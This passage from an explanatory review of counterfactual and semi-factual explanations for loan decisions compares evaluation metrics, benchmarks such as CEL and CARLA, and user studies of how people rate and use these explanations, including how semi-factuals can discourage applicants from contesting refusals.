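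In tests on three data sets, the genetic version of S-GEN beat adapted versions of DiCE and PIECE, as well as one other method, on gain, plausibility, robustness and diversity. S-GEN's scoring formula rewards all four, whereas DiCE was designed to cross the decision boundary rather than stay away from it. The tests measured gain only as the distance moved within permitted limits, so they don't show that anyone would be better off. An applicant who borrows up to the limit moves from a score of 0.60 to 0, where the model's evidence that she can repay is weakest.

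### What people say they prefer

Kenny and Huang asked 15 people to rate the usefulness of semi-factuals and counterfactuals for six loan decisions on a scale from 1 to 5. For the three approvals, semi-factuals averaged 3.60 and counterfactuals, which described how the applicant could have lost the loan, averaged 2.33. For the three refusals, semi-factuals averaged 2.6 and counterfactuals averaged 4.53.

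Aryal and Keane (2026) try to make semi-factuals more useful by adding a reason. In their example, a customer who asked for $20,000 learns that he could have borrowed $65,000 because his credit score is fair. Their program moves from the query point to the semi-factual in small steps and uses SHAP to measure how much each feature contributes to the decision at each step. It keeps the semi-factual for which the key feature's contribution falls most consistently, and gives the feature whose contribution rises most consistently as the reason.

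This requires a model in which features interact, such as the random forest they used. In the lender's original formula, changing only income leaves the contributions of debt and applications the same, so the program could not give a reason.

In two studies with 15 people each, every participant saw 32 loan scenarios, half of them refusals, and picked the more useful of two explanations.

| Choice offered | Preferred option | Approvals | Refusals |
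|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-factual with or without a reason | with a reason | 69% | 80% |
| Semi-factual that their method rates good or bad | good | 69% | 81% |

The good semi-factuals in the second study differed from the bad ones in both distance and the pattern of contributions, so the study can't show which difference people noticed. The reported significance (p < 0.0001) also seems to be calculated as if all 240 choices per outcome were independent, although each person made 16 of them. Neither study offered a counterfactual, so the 80% doesn't contradict the low ratings that Kenny and Huang found for semi-factuals after a refusal. All three studies measured opinions, not whether people made better decisions.

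### Discouraging people from contesting a refusal

Kenny and Keane see it as an advantage that semi-factuals can reduce negative emotions and make a prediction seem incontestable, and they suggest using them for bad news such as a loan refusal. In their review, Aryal and Keane treat much the same effect as a danger, because semi-factuals can persuade people to accept an outcome they ought to question. Kenny and Huang worry that semi-factuals will make a rejected applicant's position look hopeless, which is one reason they focused on approvals instead.

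A lender doesn't have to lie to create this impression. All three of these statements are true of the loan applicant:

- Even if your income had been 35, we would still have refused you.
- Even if your debt had been 10, we would still have refused you.
- Even if you had made only 3 recent applications, we would still have refused you.

She might conclude that nothing she could do would help, but any two of these changes together would have got her approved. The third statement could also stop her from checking whether the lender had recorded too many applications.

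A semi-factual can also hide discrimination. Suppose another lender uses the same formula but subtracts 0.10 from every woman's score, and a woman scores −0.30 after the deduction. "Even if you had been a man, we would still have refused you" is true, because her score would have been −0.20, but the lender still treated her worse for being a woman.

Semi-factuals can save refused applicants from wasted effort. Without one, the applicant with an income of 10 might spend years paying off her debt and then be refused again. But telling her that paying it off would not be enough could also mislead her, because with no debt she would need an income of only 12. If the lender adds this counterfactual, she learns both that paying off the debt would not be enough by itself and how little more income she would need.

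## How can one tell whether a method for generating counterfactuals is good?

Researchers have proposed more than 350 algorithms for generating counterfactuals (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025, *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*). A lender choosing among them has to rely mostly on scores published by the algorithms' developers, and few of those scores come from showing explanations to people.

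### The usual scorecard

Most papers report some of the same six measures: validity among the counterfactuals a method returns, *coverage* (the share of people for whom it returns one), distance, the number of changed features, a measure of realism such as density, and run time.

As with summaries for groups, an average distance means little without the coverage figure, because the average leaves out people for whom the method finds no counterfactual. Comparing two methods only on people whom both can help removes this distortion, but it also hides how often each method fails.

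Papers also define the measures differently. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) computes seven automated metrics. *CONFEX* (2025), which presents a new method, uses a different set, and CEL, the benchmark by Furman et al., uses a third set.

| Measure | *Do Metrics …?* | *CONFEX* | CEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | L1 | L1 | Euclidean (L2), combined with a count of changed categories for mixed data |
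| Changed features | number | not among its main measures | fraction of all features |
| Realism | average distance to the nearest training cases | Local Outlier Factor, reduced to +1 or −1 | log-density under a normalizing flow |

The number of features changed and the fraction of features changed give the same ranking of methods on one data set, but can give different rankings across several. Changing one feature out of 3 gives a lower count but a higher fraction (0.33) than changing two out of 20 (0.10).

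The realism measures can also contradict each other. On the HELOC data, every counterfactual that PPCEF generated passed the density test, but the Local Outlier Factor (LOF) marked them as extreme outliers.

### Why scores from different papers don't compare

According to Furman et al., studies differ not only in their metrics but also in their data splits, preprocessing, encodings, constraints, and the models that the counterfactuals explain. The model matters most, because a counterfactual depends on where the model's decision boundary lies. The loan applicant's smallest change is 0.60 under the lender's original formula and 0.75 under the retrained one. If two developers tested the same method, one on the original formula and the other on the retrained one, the second would report a distance 25% larger for this applicant.

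Several benchmarks have tried to remove these differences. In 2021, Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues released CARLA, a Python library that combines several methods, data sets and measures in one framework. Furman et al. say it makes comparison much easier, but object that users can still vary the models, preprocessing and constraints. De Oliveira and Martens published a benchmark of methods for tabular data the same year. Stefanowski cites Guidotti's 2024 literature review and benchmark as evidence that there is no single best method.

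### The CEL benchmark

CEL uses one fixed procedure throughout. Its 18 data sets, 13 for predicting classes and 5 for predicting numbers, range from 178 wines to 93,888 LendingClub loans. Ten of its 14 methods explain individual decisions. For classification, every method explains the same logistic regressions and small neural networks, and for numerical predictions the models are linear regressions and neural networks.

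Furman et al. use five-fold cross-validation. They divide each data set into five parts, train on four and explain cases from the fifth, then repeat this until each part has served as the test set. In each round they also train a density model for scoring realism. These are their findings for single-person methods on classification tasks:

| Measure | Strongest | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | most methods reach 100%, and PPCEF and C-CHVAE do so most consistently | CADEX is moderate on data with categories, and Artelt and Hammer's method varies most |
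| Distance | CADEX and the method of Wachter and colleagues | SACE's counterfactuals are much farther away |
| Changed features | DiCE, then the prototype method of Van Looveren and Klaise (CEGP) | CADEX comes third |
| Density | PPCEF and C-CHVAE | DiCE and CADEX are moderate |
| Run time | Wachter and colleagues, under 1 second | C-CHVAE 11.7 seconds on average, CEGP 474 |

CADEX adapts adversarial examples by restricting which changes are allowed, and SACE is a case-based method. No method is best at everything, so Furman et al. advise choosing one to suit the application. A lender that has to answer applicants on a web page might rule out CEGP simply because it is too slow.

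Some of these results are less solid than others. The paper's classification charts show seven of the ten single-person methods and omit Wachter and colleagues' method, whose closeness and speed are reported only in the conclusions. The main text also gives no coverage figures, so CADEX may lead on distance partly because it fails on some cases, probably the hard ones. Furman et al. tested no random forests or boosted trees, so their rankings don't apply to methods built for tree ensembles, such as OCEAN and FOCUS.

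In the PPCEF paper, PPCEF's counterfactuals were 1.6 to 3.5 times as far from the original inputs as those of CEGP. CEL, a later test by some of the same researchers, contradicts this, with PPCEF second on distance and ahead of CEGP. CEL uses Euclidean distance instead of L1, which probably explains part of the difference, because Euclidean distance favours many small changes over a few large ones. CEL also averages over neural networks and logistic regressions, whereas the earlier comparison covered only logistic regressions.

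For numerical predictions, Furman et al. compared only two methods, asking each to raise the prediction by 20% of the target variable's range. They conclude that the method of Wachter and colleagues beats CEARM, which uses Bayesian optimization, on all measures. It was nine times faster and its counterfactuals had a higher density. However, both methods missed the requested prediction by about 0.1 on average. The target variables run from 0 to 1, so a program that changed nothing would have missed by 0.2. If the errors are on the same scale, both methods achieved only about half of the requested increase, and counterfactuals that barely differ from a real case will naturally look realistic.

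### Winning on one's own measure

Stefanowski argues that beyond checking validity, researchers have no clear guidelines for choosing measures. Developers write particular goals into a method's objective, and their papers generally show that it beats earlier methods on those goals. Since many goals conflict, a developer can nearly always find a measure on which a new method does better. He compares the resulting proliferation of methods to what the statistician David Hand called an "illusion of progress" in classification.

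For the loan applicant, a method that minimises distance would score better on distance by suggesting raising income to 36, and one that follows the pattern in the data would score better on realism by suggesting an income of 42 and a debt of 15. The lender could have predicted both results from the two methods' objectives, so it learns nothing new from the scores.

CEL has this problem too, although it runs every method under the same conditions. PPCEF optimises density under a normalizing flow, and CEL scores realism by density under a masked autoregressive flow, a type of normalizing flow. Furman et al. justify this choice by citing the PPCEF paper, in which Wielopolski and colleagues found this flow superior. Furman and Zięba co-wrote both papers, and Stefanowski, whose criticism applies here, co-wrote the PPCEF paper.

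PPCEF's high score is therefore weak evidence that it produces more realistic counterfactuals than its rivals. The score isn't purely an artefact, though, because C-CHVAE also does well and uses an autoencoder instead of a flow. The CEL paper concludes that SACE fits the data manifold best, although PPCEF and C-CHVAE lead on density. That conclusion may rest on an outlier measure such as LOF. If so, which method appears most realistic depends on the measure, even within one benchmark.

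CEL also trains its density model on cases labelled by the decisions of the model being explained, not by actual outcomes. If real applicants fell into the forest's accidental pocket of approvals between incomes of 31 and 32, CEL would count them as ordinary approvals, and a counterfactual that landed among them could score well on realism. The measure therefore partly tests faithfulness to the model being explained.

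A fairer test uses a measure that none of the competing methods optimise. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* includes one possible measure, the *oracle score*, which checks whether two independently trained classifiers both place the counterfactual in the desired class. If one classifier were the lender's retrained formula, the raise to 36 would fail this check and the debt of 9 would pass. But the check is no longer independent of the method when developers build agreement between models into the search, as Duell and colleagues do in AVCG.

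### Asking people to rate explanations

Even a neutral score shows only that a counterfactual has some mathematical property, not that the property helps anyone. In 2021, Keane and colleagues surveyed 100 studies of counterfactual methods and found that 21% included a user evaluation. Many of these evaluations compared giving people a counterfactual with giving them no explanation, and only 7% of the papers compared different counterfactual algorithms. *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Domnich, Välja and colleagues, 2024) reports these figures and presents a data set called CounterEval, intended to fill the gap.

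Domnich and colleagues wrote 30 short scenarios, mostly from the output of real counterfactual programs, and altered some to cover a wider range of quality. Some suggested a raise of €1,000, others a raise of €10,000, and some proposed changing a person's age or lowering their education. An online panel of 206 people rated every scenario on eight qualities, taking 42 minutes on average. The researchers removed 10 people who failed checks for careless answers.

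Ratings of nearly all qualities correlated positively with one another, and all of them correlated positively with overall satisfaction. Only complexity and fairness had no significant correlation with each other. Raters seem to have formed one general impression of each explanation, which influenced all their ratings.

In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) fitted a regression to the same ratings to see which qualities predict satisfaction. Each coefficient is the change in satisfaction for one extra point on that quality, with the others held fixed. Complexity runs from −2 (too simple) to 2 (too complex), and the other scales run from 1 to 6.

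| Quality | Question behind the rating | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Would the changes bring about the outcome? | 0.36 |
| Feasibility | Are the changes realistic to carry out? | 0.36 |
| Completeness | Does the explanation sufficiently explain the outcome? | 0.17 |
| Complexity | Is the level of detail right? | 0.08 |
| Consistency | Do the parts fit together? | 0.07 |
| Fairness | Does it avoid bias and sensitive features? | 0.02 (not significant) |
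| Understandability | Is the wording clear? | −0.07 |

Together the seven ratings explain 76% of the variation in satisfaction. Without trust and feasibility, the other five still explain 58%, which fits the idea that a single general impression underlies the ratings. The negative coefficient for understandability probably reflects this overlap between ratings rather than a dislike of clear wording.

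Trust and feasibility may be prominent partly because of how the questionnaire measured satisfaction. Participants agreed or disagreed that the scenario "effectively explains how to reach a different outcome". An explanation does that if its changes are possible and would work, which is almost exactly what participants were asked about under feasibility and trust. A question about grounds for contesting a decision might have given fairness more weight.

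Raters also did not see the model when they judged whether a change would work. One DiCE counterfactual showed that a defendant would have received a better prediction with more juvenile crimes. This accurately described a flawed model, but a rater would surely have given it a low score for trust. Such ratings therefore favor explanations that match people's expectations, even when an auditor would want to know that the model behaves differently.

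None of the ratings is a computed property such as L1 distance, so the study can't show whether closer or sparser counterfactuals satisfy people more. The average complexity rating was −0.26, slightly on the side of "too simple", and raters were slightly more satisfied with explanations they found more complex. These results hint that scorecards that always reward fewer changes may not match what people prefer.

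The evidence that raters' backgrounds are related to how they rate is weaker than the paper suggests. Domnich and colleagues clustered raters by rating pattern and tested whether six background factors differed between the clusters. Machine-learning experience (p = 0.030) and medical background (p = 0.016) did, but with six tests a cautious threshold would be about 0.008, which neither result meets.

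Since ratings are expensive to collect, Domnich and colleagues also trained language models to predict whether the average rating would be low, medium or high. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The best fine-tuned model was right 85% of the time overall and 81% of the time for scenarios it had not seen. But for trust in unseen scenarios it was right only 50% of the time, no better than before the training. ERR Novaator's *Doktoritöö*, an Estonian news report on Domnich's doctoral thesis, states that the models predicted realism and trustworthiness best, which doesn't match these figures. The figures are rough, since each quality had only six unseen test items. A developer who tuned a method to raise the predicted ratings could end up with explanations that people would not rate highly.

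### Testing what people can do with an explanation

Ratings don't show whether someone has understood an explanation. *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) tested understanding with 252 people and fictional loan refusals. Half the participants saw a counterfactual with a single value for each feature. The others saw a range for each feature, and any combination of values within those ranges would be approved. The single values might be an income of 36, a debt of 12 and 4 applications, and the ranges an income of 36 to 60, a debt of 0 to 12 and at most 4 applications.

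Participants answered twelve questions. In each, they had to say which change would get the application approved, predict the decision on a new application, or say which feature of an approved application would most easily lead to a rejection if it changed.

| Measure | Single values | Ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (of 12) | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Self-reported understanding (of 25) | 13.49 | 18.33 |
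| Confident predictions (of 4) | 1.31 | 2.17 |

Participants shown ranges were also more satisfied. The choice of table, sentence or chart made no clear difference to understanding, though people shown charts finished about two minutes sooner than those shown sentences.

This is the clearest difference between formats in any of these studies, but the questions suited ranges well. Someone who sees that income must be at least 36 can check whether a new application meets that condition and see which feature is closest to its limit. Of the 125 participants who saw single values, 45 described assuming that applications near the counterfactual would probably be approved, which isn't always true. Ranges can also leave out applications that the lender would approve, such as one with an income of 38 and a debt of 13, which lies outside the ranges above. They also reveal more about the model, which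 a lender may resist.

People who felt they understood more answered more questions correctly, as did people who gave more confident predictions. Together, the two measures explained 24% of the variation in correct answers. Part of this link may come from the format, since ranges raised all three scores. The study therefore gives limited support for using self-reported understanding to compare explanations of the same format.

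### Counterfactuals against a list of reasons

Upadhyay and colleagues compared counterfactuals with *reason codes* to see whether a counterfactual is the right format for someone who wants to reapply. Reason codes, which are already common in credit scoring, list the most important features in order. The loan applicant would learn from them that income matters most, then debt, then recent applications, but not how much any of these must change.

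Participants acted as career counsellors for invented students whose internship applications had failed. Each student had zero to five stars in each of four skills, and a hidden formula decided who was accepted. Participants saw either a counterfactual or a ranked list of three skills, then chose up to four courses from a three-semester timetable. Each course added one star. The students needed the internship quickly, so participants earned a larger bonus for successful plans that took fewer semesters.

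The timetable represented circumstances that the lender's or employer's program doesn't know about. In *aligned* tasks, the student could finish the courses named in the counterfactual in two semesters. In *misaligned* tasks those courses took three semesters, although another successful plan took only two. The results cover 100 participants:

| Result | Counterfactual | Reason codes |
|---|---|---|
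| Successful reapplications | 78.5% | 77.2% |
| Average semesters, aligned | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| Average semesters, misaligned | 2.90 | 2.47 |
| Participants who preferred the format | 74% | 26% |

The difference in success was not significant. In misaligned tasks, most people followed the counterfactual exactly, so roughly nine in ten successful plans took the full three semesters, compared with about half for reason codes. People who saw reason codes were more likely to weigh time against the importance of each skill.

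In a second experiment, reason codes that also showed how important each skill was brought no significant improvement. In a third, two counterfactuals led to more successful reapplications than reason codes did, but in misaligned tasks the plans still took longer. This partly supports offering several counterfactuals, though two may be too few to include one that suits the person.

Upadhyay and colleagues built the misaligned timetable to make the counterfactual's advice slow, and they describe the result as showing that such cases exist, not how common they are. The hidden formula was also linear, so one ranking of skills was correct for every student. A ranking could be much less reliable for a model in which the effect of one feature depends on another.

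Participants preferred counterfactuals by nearly three to one, even though reason codes served them better in misaligned tasks and about equally well in other tasks. *Features of Explainability* (2022) similarly found people slightly more satisfied with counterfactuals than with plain descriptions of a decision. Ratings of satisfaction and trust, which user studies most often measure, are therefore poor substitutes for testing whether people reach a better outcome.

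All these experiments concern people who want to understand a decision or change their own situation, and Upadhyay and colleagues deliberately left contesting a decision out of their study. Freiesleben, Meding and König address contesting decisions in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!*. According to *Best Paper Award at AIES 2026 for Work on Algorithmic Contestability* (2026), a notice from the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), they show that counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors (another explanation method) are not sufficient to overturn a decision. They identify three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal: equally good models that disagree about the case, incorrect feature values, and neglected evidence that should have overruled the decision. If the lender's file wrongly lists 4 recent applications, the counterfactual about applications can show the applicant which entry to check,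 but she needs proof that she made only 2 to get the refusal reversed.
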